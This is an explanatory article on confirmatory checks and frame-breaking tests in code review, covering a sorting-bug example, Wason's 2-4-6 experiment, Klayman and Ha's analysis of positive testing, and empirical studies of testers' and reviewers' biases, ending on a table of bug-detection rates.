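# Confirmatory checking and frame-breaking tests in the review of code and solutions

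## What is the difference between a confirmatory check and a frame-breaking test?

In code review, someone other than the author examines code, usually before it joins the team's shared codebase. Google requires a review for almost every change. The author uploads the change with a written description, one or more colleagues comment, the author revises, and a colleague marks the change "looks good to me". Google's reviewers look at the design and the tests as well as the code. Someone checking an answer to a programming-contest problem, or another kind of worked solution, is in much the same position as a code reviewer.

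The reviewer is now often a language model. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes that AI coding agents had proposed to projects on GitHub. About 61% had received no review. Of the rest, AI systems alone had reviewed 59%, people alone 10%, and both together 31%. In the projects that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) covers, the share of agent-written changes merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for changes written by people.

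Code usually reaches a reviewer, human or model, with examples, tests, a description of what it does, and perhaps a remark about the cases it covers. These and the assumptions behind them make up the solution's *frame*. The frame saves the reviewer a good deal of time, but it comes from the same author as the code, and an author who overlooked a case in the program may well have overlooked it in the examples too.

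In a *confirmatory check*, the reviewer takes the input, expected result or standard from the frame. In a *frame-breaking test*, the reviewer derives the input or expected result independently of the frame, and the test must be legal. These are working terms, not standard ones in software testing or psychology, and they build on older ideas that need explaining first.

### Specifications, oracles and counterexamples

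A *specification* is a statement of what a program should do. A *legal input* is an input that satisfies every constraint in the specification.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, the program's output, and the *test oracle*, which supplies the verdict on whether that output is correct. Its example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To judge that answer, one must know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. That knowledge might come from a written rule, a second program, an earlier version of the same program or a person. For most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and testers call the difficulty of obtaining a reliable verdict the oracle problem.

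A *counterexample* is a legal input on which the solution gives a wrong result. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, put this formally. They treat "this program solves the problem" as a claim of the form H(x) ⇒ P(x): whenever an input x meets the stated conditions H, the program's answer on x is right. A counterexample is an input x* for which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false. Checking a proposed counterexample therefore takes two steps. A validator script confirms that x* obeys the constraints. Then the suspect program A and a known correct program A* both run on x*, and the counterexample stands if A(x*) ≠ A*(x*). (The comparison only works if each input has a single right answer, so Sinha and colleagues left out problems that allow several.)

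One counterexample shows that a program is wrong, but passing tests can show that it is right only if they cover every legal input.

### The second largest value

Suppose the specification reads: given a list of whole numbers containing at least two different values, return the second largest distinct value. Somebody submits one line in the programming language Python:

`return sorted(xs)[-2]`

Here `sorted(xs)` puts the list `xs` in ascending order, and `[-2]` picks the second-to-last item. The author adds a note, "Sorts the list and returns the next-to-last value; negative numbers are fine", and two examples without repeated values, [1, 2, 3] with the answer 2 and [10, 4, 7] with the answer 7.

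Both examples pass, but [5, 5, 3] fails. The program sorts it into [3, 5, 5] and returns 5, but the right answer is 3, the second-largest distinct value. Since the list is legal, it is a counterexample. In general, the program fails on a legal list exactly when the largest value occurs more than once, because a second copy then occupies the next-to-last place. Removing duplicates before sorting, with `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, fixes the bug.

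A failure counts against a program only if the specification allows the input. The list [5, 5] has only one distinct value, so the specification excludes it. A slightly different task would exclude [5, 5, 3] as well. *IntentCoding* (2026) reproduces a real contest problem that asks for the position of the second largest element and requires all values to be distinct. Under that condition, ordinary sorting is a sound way to find the second largest. The problem's two sample lists contain no repeats, and neither do those in the example above, so a reader could not distinguish the two tasks by their samples alone. Which inputs are legal depends on the specification, and reading the examples is not enough to determine it.

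### Three ways the frame enters a review

The frame can determine which inputs a reviewer tests. A reviewer reruns [1, 2, 3] and [10, 4, 7], then makes up similar lists, such as [8, 2, 6] and [20, 30, 10]. Even if the reviewer correctly works out every expected answer from the specification, the program still returns those answers because none of the lists has a repeated maximum.

The frame can also supply the expected results. Even a test writer who thinks of repeats and picks [5, 5, 3] might read or run the code to find out what it should return. The resulting test asserts 5. This test is *fault-enforcing* because it passes on the faulty program and fails on the correct one. A test that asserts 3 does the opposite, so it is *fault-revealing*.

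Taking expected results from the code is useful for regression testing. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) describes search-based test tools that record a program's observed behaviour as the expected result, so that the tests warn developers when a later change alters that behaviour. Mughal and Bilal call this kind of oracle implementation-derived and point out that it catches later changes but not a bug that is already present. They also count existing tests as part of the implementation, because the systems they reviewed treat those tests as a record of what the code currently does. Of the 83 studies in their review, 17 drew their verdicts mainly from the code or its existing tests, 35 from a written description of intended behaviour, and 17 from only the model's own knowledge. They advise asking what one would point to in defending a verdict. To defend the 5, the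 test writer could point only to the program under review.

An author's tests need the same scrutiny. Advinans's reviewer guide makes reviewers responsible for ensuring that tests are "correct, sensible, and useful", because "Tests do not test themselves".

Finally, the frame can supply the standard for judging the output. Suppose a reviewer works out by hand what [5, 5, 3] should give, without looking at the code, but takes the author's note as the description of the task. The reviewer sorts the list, takes the next-to-last value and gets 5, and the program also returns 5. This shows that the program does what its author wrote that it does, which was not in doubt. A reviewer can also take a limit on scope from the frame, by assuming from the examples that the task covers only lists without repeats and rejecting [5, 5, 3] as invalid input. That would be correct in the contest problem, but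 here it discards the counterexample.

In Google's account of its review process, one of the approvals a change needs is a check that the code is appropriate and "does what the author claims it does", a phrase that invites this slip. The same account also has reviewers check that the change does its intended job and has proper tests, so it would be unfair to read the phrase as a policy of taking authors at their word. Still, the two standards agree only where the claim matches the specification. "Next-to-last value" and "second largest distinct value" give different answers on exactly the lists where the program is wrong. Adopting the author's standard also does more damage than copying one expected result from the code, because the reviewer will then misjudge every test that depends on the difference instead of spoiling just one.

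A check's input and expected answer can come from different sources. If the author had supplied [5, 5, 3] with the answer 5 as a third example, a reviewer who reworked the answer from the specification would have caught the error, even though the input came from the author's frame. The test writer who asserted 5 chose [5, 5, 3] unprompted but took the answer from the frame, so the test missed the error. Both checks fall under both definitions, so for a mixed check, identifying the source of each part is more useful than arguing over the label.

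Independence also has degrees. When the oracle is another program, Mughal and Bilal rank an independently developed reference above a comparison among existing programs, and rank agreement among several programs written by the same model last. This ranking is conceptual and they did not measure it, but the example makes it plausible, because a model that has written `sorted(xs)[-2]` once may write it again, and the two copies will agree on 5.

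### Origin, outcome and motive

A test is frame-breaking because of where it comes from, whether or not it passes. Suppose a reviewer notices the word "distinct" in the specification, decides to try a repeated value, and writes down [5, 3, 3] with the answer 3. The reviewer derived this test independently of the author's examples. The faulty program sorts the list into [3, 3, 5] and returns 3, so the test passes. Trying a repeated value was the right idea, but the reviewer needed to repeat the largest number to expose the fault. Random inputs can miss it too. If a generator draws three numbers independently from 1 to 1,000, the largest will occur twice, with a smaller third number, only about once in 667 draws. A generator that ignores the author's examples will therefore still produce mostly passing tests. The repaired program also passes on [5, 5, 3], and from that the reviewer learns something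 about repeated values that the supplied examples could not have shown.

A test with an unusual-looking input can also be confirmatory. The list [-1, -4, -2] resembles neither of the supplied examples, but the author's note already mentions negative numbers. A reviewer who sorts this list and reads off -2 has taken the input from the note and the answer from the author's recipe, and has not tested the assumption that no value repeats. The list [5, 5, 3] looks more ordinary, but it tests that assumption because 5 appears twice.

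A confirmatory check is also different from confirmation bias, which is a tendency rather than an act. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier research, describes the bias as a tendency to pay more attention to information that confirms our beliefs, and uses it to explain why testers design more tests of a program's expected behaviour than tests that could reveal failures. But a script that reruns the author's examples after every change performs confirmatory checks without having any beliefs. A person may also run the supplied examples first for a good reason, since a program that fails its own examples needs no further study. Conversely, a reviewer who is convinced that the code is right may happen to try [5, 5, 3], see the 5, and explain it away. The number of confirmatory checks in a review therefore does not by itself measure the reviewer's bias.

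### Two meanings of "positive test"

Much of the research on these questions speaks of "positive tests", and psychologists and software testers mean different things by the phrase.

In psychology, *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) classifies tests by what the tester expects. A positive test examines a case the tester expects to have the property of interest, and a negative test examines a case the tester expects to lack it. For an astrophysicist with a hypothesis about which kinds of stars have planets, pointing the telescope at a star that fits the hypothesis is a positive test, and pointing it at one that does not fit is a negative test. Either test may give a result the astrophysicist did not expect. Klayman and Ha used the distinction to reinterpret an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason in which people had to discover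 a rule about numbers. They argued that a habit of running positive tests is not the same as a preference for tests that are likely to verify one's beliefs.

Software testers class a test as positive or negative by its input. Developsense's *Very Short Blog Posts (36)* defines a positive test as one that meets every required and explicitly declared condition for the desired outcome, and a negative test as one that violates at least one of them. The standard negative test uses invalid input. CWDS's *Negative Test*, an entry in a California state glossary, gives the example of typing 11 characters into a field that allows only 10. ISTQB's *Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing* defines negative testing more broadly, as testing a system in a way "for which it was not intended to be used". Some testers also call a test negative when the specification doesn't cover its input.

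In the 1990s, studies of software testers began to use psychologists' terms. In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) used "positive test strategy" for the tendency to choose test cases to support a hypothesis, and looked for it in people testing programs. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (1994) called the same tendency a bias and suggested that tests designed to disconfirm a hypothesis might work better.

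The labels can differ for the same input, such as the list [5, 5, 3]. A software tester would call it a positive test because the input is valid and the specification covers it. A psychologist would call it positive if the reviewer expects the program to handle the list correctly, and negative if the reviewer expects it to fail. If the reviewer took the list from the specification, it is a frame-breaking test whatever the reviewer expects. Even a reviewer who confidently expects 3 will learn of the fault when the program returns 5.

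## When can a test that is expected to pass reveal an error?

Psychologists have often considered tests that people expect to pass a poor way to find mistakes. Much of that reputation comes from one experiment with number triples, which Klayman and Ha later reinterpreted.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the simple rule behind them. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Each student wrote down a new triple and a reason for choosing it, the experimenter said whether the triple conformed to the rule, and the student wrote another. Students were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If the rule they announced was wrong, they continued until they found the right one, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

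Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, ten on their second, and five later, for a total of 21. One student never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer on the first attempt was that the numbers increase in steps of two.

One 19-year-old tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103, and announced a progression of adding two. She had picked the second triple to be more complex and the third to try her theory on odd numbers. All three triples go up by two, so each got a "yes" and none could have shown her that the rule was wider than hers. After that rule was rejected, she tried 1, 5, 9 and announced that the middle number was the mean of the outer two. When that was rejected too, she announced that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the same rule in other words. She eventually gave up. A 25-year-old began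 with even numbers and regular steps, but then tried 6, 4, 2 and 2, 6, 8 and 1, 17, 23. Her first announcement, "ascending numbers", was correct and came after nine triples and nine minutes.

Wason compared each triple with the reasons the student had given up to that point, then divided the number of incompatible triples by the number of compatible ones. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first was wrong. The successful students mostly tried triples that conflicted with their earlier reasons, while the others wrote about four compatible triples for every incompatible one.

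This comparison is limited because the group of six is small and the students chose their own way of testing. The six also tested more, averaging 8.0 triples before announcing a rule against 3.68 for the rest, so the ratio does not separate the effect of the kind of test from that of the amount of testing. The instructions asked students to use as few triples as possible, which gave them little encouragement to keep testing.

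A "no" was not enough to make progress, either. A student who believes the rule is "increasing by two" and tries 6, 4, 2 expects a "no", gets one, and keeps the belief. Wason pointed out that only a "yes" to a triple that breaks the supposed rule could eliminate it.

### Which tests can refute which hypotheses

Klayman and Ha agreed that the students' tests could not have exposed their error, but attributed this to the match between the tests and this particular task. Let H be the set of triples that fit the student's hypothesis, and R the set that fit the true rule. A positive test, in the psychologists' sense, uses a triple in H, and a negative test uses one outside it. The hypothesis is false if some triple belongs to only one of these sets. A positive test can therefore refute it only if H contains a triple that R lacks, and a negative test only if R contains a triple that H lacks.

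The table works this out for the hypothesis "increasing by 2".

| Relation | True rule R | Can a positive test refute H? | Can a negative test refute H? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H equals R | increasing by 2 | No: 6, 8, 10 gets the expected "yes" | No: 2, 4, 7 gets the expected "no" |
| H narrower than R | increasing | No: 6, 8, 10 gets "yes", like every triple in H | Yes: 2, 4, 7 gets "yes" |
| H broader than R | consecutive even numbers, increasing | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets "no" | No: 2, 4, 7 gets "no", like every triple outside H |
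| H and R overlap | three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets "no" | Yes: 4, 6, 2 gets "yes" |
| H and R disjoint | decreasing | Yes, always: 6, 8, 10 gets "no" | Yes: 9, 5, 1 gets "yes" |

Wason's students were in the second row, where positive tests are useless. (The last row could not arise in his task, because 2, 4, 6 already fitted both the rule and the hypothesis.) In the third row, the advice to try cases you expect to fail would be just as misleading, because all of them do fail. Someone testing a hypothesis usually can't tell which row applies.

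"Seeking disconfirmation" can thus mean either trying cases that the hypothesis says will lack the property or trying the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper, whose view of science Wason had in mind, recommended the second. The two coincide in the 2-4-6 task, and Klayman and Ha argued that researchers later confused them.

### Why positive testing is often a good bet

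Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a certain disease. A doctor predicts which 100 people have it but is right about only 50, so the hypothesis wrongly includes 50 people and misses 50 others. If the doctor examines someone predicted to have the disease (a positive test), the chance of finding an error is 50 in 100. If the doctor examines someone predicted not to have it, the chance is 50 in 9,900, or about one in 200. In this example, the positive test is 99 times as likely to refute the hypothesis.

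Klayman and Ha derived the general relation. Write t for the share of all cases that truly have the property, and assume that the hypothesis picks out the same share. Let z+ be the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis and z− the chance that a negative test does. A hypothesis of the right size must wrongly include exactly as many cases as it wrongly leaves out, so t × z+ = (1 − t) × z−, and therefore

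z+ / z− = (1 − t) / t

Positive tests are more likely than negative tests to reveal an error when fewer than half of all cases have the property and the hypothesis predicts about the right number of them. Their advantage grows as the property gets rarer. Klayman and Ha thought that both conditions usually hold outside the laboratory, because people tend to ask about the minority of cases, such as stars with planets or patients with schizophrenia, and do not take seriously a hypothesis that predicts far too many or too few. They relied more on argument than on measurement. McKenzie, in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, reports later experiments that support part of their view, in which people asked to phrase an "if ... then" hypothesis tended to phrase it in terms of rare events.

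The 2-4-6 task meets the first condition but not the second. Among the million triples of whole numbers from 1 to 100, 161,700 are increasing, so the property is fairly rare, but only 96 of those go up by two. A student who tested random triples that didn't fit the "increasing by two" hypothesis would have a 16% chance of refuting it with each one, but no chance with triples that did fit.

Positive testing can also be a poor choice when the errors it cannot find are the most harmful. For a serious infectious disease, the undetected cases matter most, and these can be found only among people who tested negative. Sometimes only positive tests are practical. A university admissions committee sees how the students it accepted do but learns almost nothing about those it rejected, so its criteria can become too strict without anyone noticing.

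Even then, the tests alone do not force a wrong conclusion. McKenzie, following later work by Klayman, argues that the students went wrong when they evaluated their results, because they did not allow for what their triples could never have shown. Someone who tries three triples that go up by two makes no mistake in concluding only that such triples fit the rule.

### From number rules to programs

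Applying Klayman and Ha's scheme to code review is an inference, since they were not writing about software. Let H now be the set of legal inputs on which the reviewer thinks the program is right, which for a reviewer about to approve it is all of them. Let R be the set of legal inputs on which the program is right. If the program is faulty, R lacks at least one legal input, so H is broader than R and the third row of the table applies. Every counterexample lies inside H, so a reviewer can find one with a positive test, which is a legal input that the program ought to handle. No legal input can serve as a negative test, because the reviewer expects the program to be right on all of them.

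So a reviewer can find a failure without expecting one. But positive tests can miss errors when they all come from a narrow part of the legal inputs, much like the tests Wason's students chose. The students started from the triple 2, 4, 6, a correct instance that suggested a much narrower pattern than the true one, as an author's examples do for a reviewer. In 18 of the 22 cases where the first announced rule was wrong, the reason the student had given for the first triple was at least part of that rule. A reviewer who tries larger or negative numbers without testing the assumption behind the examples is like the student who moved to 99, 101, 103.

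The analogy fails in several ways. The student's hypothesis was too narrow, and the evidence against it was an unexpected "yes" from outside it, whereas the reviewer's claim is too broad, and the evidence against it is an unexpected failure from inside it. "Try something you expect not to work" was good advice for the student, but a reviewer who follows it may end up testing illegal inputs, which the specification doesn't cover. The argument from rarity doesn't carry over either, since most programs that reach review are probably right on most of their inputs. Positive tests suit the reviewer because all the counterexamples are in H.

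The experimenter also gave the students a reliable verdict on every triple, whereas a reviewer has to work out the right output and may get it wrong. But the reviewer has an easier goal. The students had to replace a wrong rule with the right one, while a reviewer already has the specification and needs only one counterexample to reject the program.

Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, found that undergraduates consistently looked for disconfirmation when they only had to assess a hypothesis. The pattern changed when the students also had to come up with the hypothesis, as in the 2-4-6 task. Farris and Revlin interpreted this as a different kind of reasoning, in which someone who believes the rule is "even numbers" supposes for the sake of argument that it is "odd numbers" and tries 3, 5, 7. This looks like an attempt to confirm "odd numbers", but its purpose is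 to refute "even numbers". If they are right, counts of confirming triples overstate people's reluctance to test their ideas. In their third experiment, however, the choice of strategy also depended partly on how desirable the possible outcomes were, and a reviewer may well have reasons to prefer that the code pass.

### How many tests it takes

How much a narrow choice of inputs costs is easy to calculate. Suppose a share q of the inputs that a reviewer might draw triggers the fault. One test misses it with probability 1 − q. If the draws are independent, n tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is

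1 − (1 − q)^n

Inside the author's frame, the chance q that a single test reveals the fault may be 0, and then no number of tests will find it. If q is 0.2 outside the frame, ten tests find the fault with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. In Wason's task, with q at 16%, ten random triples from outside the hypothesis would have refuted "increasing by two" 83% of the time.

Passing tests are evidence to the extent that they could have failed. If a reviewer thinks a program is equally likely to be sound or to have a fault with q = 0.2, ten passing tests lower the probability of a fault from 50% to about 10%. With q = 0, they leave it at 50%. Klayman and Ha reached a similar result for hypotheses in general. With error-free feedback, the average change in belief from a positive test is proportional to the chance that the test refutes the hypothesis, and the two possible outcomes contribute equally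 to that average.

The value of q depends on both the bug and how the reviewer draws the inputs. For the second-largest-value program, q is about 1 in 667 when three numbers are drawn from 1 to 1,000, but 1 in 4 among the legal lists when they are drawn from 1 to 5, because a smaller range produces more repeats. A 90% chance of finding the fault takes about 1,500 tests with the wide range and eight with the narrow one.

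Independence is also a strong assumption. Ten lists made by changing the digits of one list share its structure, so if the first misses the fault, the other nine probably will too. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises a wrong output. If that happens only half the time, a q of 0.2 is effectively 0.1, and the chance that ten tests reveal the fault falls from 89% to 65%.

### Does it help to have a specific alternative in mind?

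People are often advised to test a belief against a specific alternative. In *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996) quote a psychology textbook's claim that people test hypotheses in a relatively unbiased way if they have a clearly stated alternative in mind. The claim was based on work by Trope and Mackie (1987), who had people make up questions about a category. Participants asked questions that could distinguish between two possibilities when the experimenters named the alternative, but not when the experimenters left it open.

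An experiment by Skov and Sherman supports the same conclusion. Participants had to find out whether an invisible creature was a Glom or a Fizo, and could see how common various features were in each group. For instance, 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wear hula hoops, while 28% of Gloms and 32% of Fizos eat iron ore. Most people sensibly preferred to ask about features like hula hoops, where the two groups differ a lot.

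Doherty and colleagues accepted these results but thought that the textbook claimed too much, since the display had already set the two percentages side by side, which was the hard part. They contrasted it with an earlier study by Kern and Doherty, in which 65 advanced medical students had to decide which of two invented diseases a patient with a fever and a rash had. The students learned that 84% of people with disease A get the rash, and could uncover one of three hidden figures. The useful one was the percentage of people with disease B who get the rash, because a rash cannot distinguish the diseases if both produce it equally often. Only 11 students chose that figure on both of two problems, when random choice would have produced about seven. Most students did not check how often the alternative disease produced the rash, even though the problem named that disease throughout.

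From this and five new experiments with 567 students, Doherty and colleagues concluded that people choose informative evidence when the task lays out what each hypothesis predicts, but choose badly when they have to look for it. Motivation may also matter. In *Contextual Effects in Hypothesis Testing*, participants mostly sought information that separated a hypothesis (the person is a painter) from a named alternative (an architect). Participants whom the experimenters had made afraid of being wrong did this more often than those who mainly wanted to settle the matter.

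Findings conflict on whether asking people to consider several hypotheses improves their performance on the 2-4-6 task. Freedman (1992), in *Scientific Induction*, reviewed studies in which it did and one, by Tweney and colleagues, in which it made performance worse. He then had 120 students work alone or in groups of about four, stating either one hypothesis or two before each triple. The hidden rule was "any three different numbers". Holding two hypotheses did not significantly raise the success rate. It did cut the average number of triples from 16.1 to 10.5, while the number that contradicted a hypothesis rose from 5.5 to 8.3. Groups did better than individuals, and when students held two hypotheses, groups also ran more tests for which the two predicted different results.

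The advice backfired in a harder task. In *When Falsification Fails*, Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt asked 20 science students to work out the laws of motion of a computer-simulated universe by firing particles through it. Students told to generate several hypotheses and try to falsify them did significantly worse than students without such instructions. The sample is small, and because the instructions combined two pieces of advice, the result cannot be attributed to generating several hypotheses alone. Garavan and colleagues suggest that the combination may be too much to keep in mind for someone who does not yet understand what is going on.

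A code reviewer is usually better placed than those 20 students, because the specification already states the right rule. Considering multiple hypotheses may also help reviewers. Freedman cites McDonald's 1990 finding that it helped only when the true rule was a subset of what people had first supposed. A faulty program fits this condition if the reviewer first supposes that it always works, because it handles only a subset of inputs correctly. But reviewers may not think of alternatives unprompted. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues observe that people often ignore advice to consider alternatives and instead test one hypothesis after another until one seems good enough.

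Wason thought that an alternative hypothesis was unnecessary. He wrote that to attack a rule, one only has to find a case that resembles the earlier successes but does not conform to the rule. The equivalent in review is a legal input that breaks a pattern in the author's examples, and a reviewer can try one without any theory of what the bug might be. A specific suspicion helps the reviewer choose which pattern to break, provided the reviewer works out what it predicts. For example, a reviewer who suspects that the code counts repeated values separately can look for a list on which doing so changes the answer, whereas "there may be a problem with edge cases" is too vague to suggest an input.

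## Do human testers and reviewers mainly test what should work?

People who test software mostly test behaviour that the specification describes. Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues (2005), in *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, report that testers ran about four tests designed to show that the program works for every test that challenged it. Their review, first published in 1993, draws on the group's own studies, some of realistic testing tasks and some modelled on psychology experiments.

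### The four-to-one ratio

Teasley and colleagues ran two experiments in which people with varying expertise did functional testing, which means trying out a program to see whether it meets its specification. Participants tended to test only the functions the specification explicitly described. Greater expertise and more complete specifications reduced this tendency, but only partly.

*Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* describes a study that varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification, and whether the program contained errors. Positive test bias appeared in every condition. It weakened somewhat with expertise and with fuller specifications, but in some cases it grew stronger when the program contained errors. That last result is unfortunate because faulty programs most need challenging tests. Perhaps testers who see a failure return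 to ordinary inputs for their next few tests, but this is a guess.

In a second study, testers talked aloud as they worked, and the specification seemed to drive their hypotheses. But Leventhal and colleagues report that even skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one, tested against it, and still favoured positive tests.

These experiments are over 30 years old, but a more recent survey gives similar figures. In *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm asked 60 practitioners what share of their tests were negative, meaning tests that use a system in ways its makers did not intend. Thirty-five put the share below 25%, 17 put it above, and eight did not know. A four-to-one ratio of positive to negative tests would make it 20%. The practitioners were estimating, not counting, and their answers varied by job: 72% of the testers and quality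 assurance staff put the share below 25%, while many managers and developers thought it was higher. The survey also found that 60% preferred adapting existing test cases to writing new ones. Adapting tests saves work, but an adapted test often keeps the assumptions of the original.

The ratio does not show that testers choose badly. It makes sense to try ordinary input first, because a program that fails on it is useless, and Klayman and Ha's defence of positive testing applies here too. The ratio also groups together tests of very different value. In the second-largest-value example, the list [5, 5, 3] is a positive test in the testers' sense, because it is valid input that the specification covers. A list containing a word instead of a number is a negative test, but only [5, 5, 3] is a counterexample. Someone who runs four positive tests for every negative one may be exploring the valid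 inputs thoroughly or may be rerunning the author's examples.

### Do negative tests find more faults?

What negative tests find is a better measure than how many there are. In *Quality of Testing in Test Driven Development*, Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark asked 14 master's students to write and test a program that calculates bowling scores. Half used test-driven development, writing each test before the code that should pass it, and the other half wrote their tests after the code. All the programs had the same interface, so the researchers could run each student's tests on everyone else's program.

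The students wrote 146 positive tests and 71 negative ones. A test counted as negative if it used the program in a way the requirements did not specify. The positive tests produced 226 failures across the programs, about 1.5 per test, and the negative tests produced 348, about 4.9 per test.

Čaušević and colleagues also scored the quality of each test. They rated every program by the share of all the students' tests that it passed. A test's score was the sum of the ratings of the programs that failed it, so a good program's failure added more to the score than a bad one's. In the test-driven group, 29% of the tests were negative, and they accounted for 65% of the group's total score. In the other group, 36% were negative, and they accounted for 74%. The two groups' total scores were almost identical.

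The researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small for statistically significant conclusions. The failures also can't be counted as separate faults, because five tests of the same unusual input can all fail on the same program for the same reason.

A more basic difficulty is deciding which student is right when the requirements don't cover a case. Suppose one student's test enters a throw that knocks down eleven pins, which is impossible in bowling, and expects an error message. Another student's program adds eleven to the score. The test fails, but if the requirements don't mention impossible throws, the two students have only made different choices. Such a test can still rate highly under the scoring method, because even the best programs can fail it. The 65% is therefore good evidence that negative tests reveal where programs differ, but weaker evidence that they find faults.

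The researchers discarded seven more tests because the tests' expected results were incorrect for the given input. In an ordinary review, someone would have had to work out whether the test or the program was at fault.

The positive tests did not make the negative ones redundant. On average, the students' tests executed about 96% of the statements in the student's own program. Code coverage, as this common measure of thoroughness is called, cannot reveal a case the student wrote no code for, because there is no statement to execute.

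### Do less biased people write better software?

If a preference for confirming evidence does harm, people with less of it should produce fewer defects. Calikli and Bener (2010) looked for this connection in *Empirical Analyses of the Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias*. They gave 36 employees of a European telecommunications company and 28 graduate students the 2-4-6 task and a written test based on another of Wason's puzzles. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule, but people often leave out the 7.

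Experience made little difference. More experienced employees did not differ significantly from less experienced ones on any measure, and more experienced students did better only on puzzles about software. *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing* (Calikli, Arslan and Bener, 2010) reported on 88 people, including staff of three smaller companies, and found no significant correlation between years of testing or development and performance on the 2-4-6 task.

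This does not necessarily contradict the 1990s finding that expertise helps, because those experiments measured how people tested programs. A tester can learn which inputs tend to break software without getting better at number puzzles.

The students did better than the company staff at abstract reasoning. They also did better on the software puzzles, though they mostly had less experience. Calikli and colleagues think courses in theoretical computer science probably trained the students to look for disproof. But people who reason well may be more likely to go to graduate school, and the company staff may have been under more stress when they took the tests.

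Enoiu and colleagues trained 12 people who had or were studying for a doctorate. All heard a presentation about cognitive biases, and one group also practised on a version of the 2-4-6 task. Both groups then had to work out how an instructor calculated a number from each roll of five dice. Both showed confirmation bias, and participants repeated similar rolls in the hope of supporting their first ideas. The group with extra practice chose its tests more cautiously, but the researchers considered the comparison inconclusive.

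Calikli and Bener studied the link between bias and defects in ten releases of one software product. For each of 124 groups of developers who had worked on the same files, they compared the group's average scores on the bias tests with the percentage of its files that proved defective. Their statistical model accounted for about 42% of the variation in that percentage between groups.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 124 groups came from a single project team of 28 people, so the same people's scores appear repeatedly. The model also included puzzle scores and the time people took, which may reflect general ability or care as much as bias. Companies also don't assign files at random, and if certain developers get the hardest files, they will have more defective files whatever their habits of thought. If the correlation holds up elsewhere, it could help a manager decide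 whose files to check first, but it wouldn't show whether teaching developers to seek disconfirmation would reduce defects.

Results for individual developers are less consistent. Calikli and colleagues had both defect records and bias scores for only five developers. The one who gave up on the 2-4-6 task had defects in 86% of the files they had created, the highest share of the five. A higher Wason ratio of incompatible to compatible triples should indicate less bias, but among the other four, the two developers with higher ratios had defects in more of their files. Those with ratios of about 1.8 had defects in 38% and 20% of their files, compared with none and 11% for those with ratios of 0.75 and 0.50. The researchers say they need more data.

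Among the company's testers, those who reported more bugs also let more defects through to customers, with a rank correlation of 0.82. On the card puzzles, none of the testers with above-average bug counts mainly chose cards that could disprove the rule. Biased testers could be reporting many minor bugs while missing serious ones, or, as Calikli and Bener point out, these testers may have received worse code and had too little time to test it. A tester's bug count is hard to interpret without knowing how many bugs there were to find.

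### What reviewers notice when they read code

Many reviewers read code without running it, so there are no tests to count. Researchers instead plant bugs in a code change and record which ones reviewers find.

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether showing reviewers a comment about one bug helps them find another of the same type, and whether it distracts them from a bug of a different type. Online, 85 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience, each reviewed one of two changes. Each change came with tests and contained three bugs, two of them of the same type. About half the developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, pointing out one of those two.

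In the first change, the comment was about a parameter that might be null. In Java, null means there is no object where the code expects one, and using it as an object makes the program fail. Reviewers seldom look for this in parameters because they expect whoever calls the code to have checked. Thirteen of the 21 developers who saw the comment found the second null bug, compared with two of the 17 who didn't.

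The comment had no significant effect on whether people found the third bug: 14 of the 17 who didn't see the comment found it, as did 14 of the 21 who did. But with such small groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real distraction caused by the comment. It is safer to conclude that any harm was smaller than the very large benefit for the null bug.

The comment on the second change pointed out a corner case, an unusual combination of conditions that the code handled wrongly. Reviewers already look for such cases, and the comment made no significant difference to whether they found the second corner case. It was found by 10 of the 22 developers who saw the comment and 8 of the 25 who did not.

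Afterwards, the researchers showed the developers the bugs and asked why they had missed them. Some had assumed that the supplied tests covered all the corner cases, and some said that the tests had led them not to think of the one they missed. These explanations came after the fact, but they describe a confirmatory check well, because the reviewers took the author's tests as a guide to which cases mattered.

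If supplied tests mislead reviewers in this way, showing the tests first should mislead them more. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) compared three review setups with 92 developers. Some saw the tests before the production code (the code that does the program's actual work), some saw the production code first, and some never saw the tests.

| What reviewers saw | Bugs found in production code | Maintainability problems found in production code | Bugs found in tests |
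|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 8% | 40% |
| Production code first | 33% | 21% | 17% |
| Production code only | 28% | 18% | not shown |

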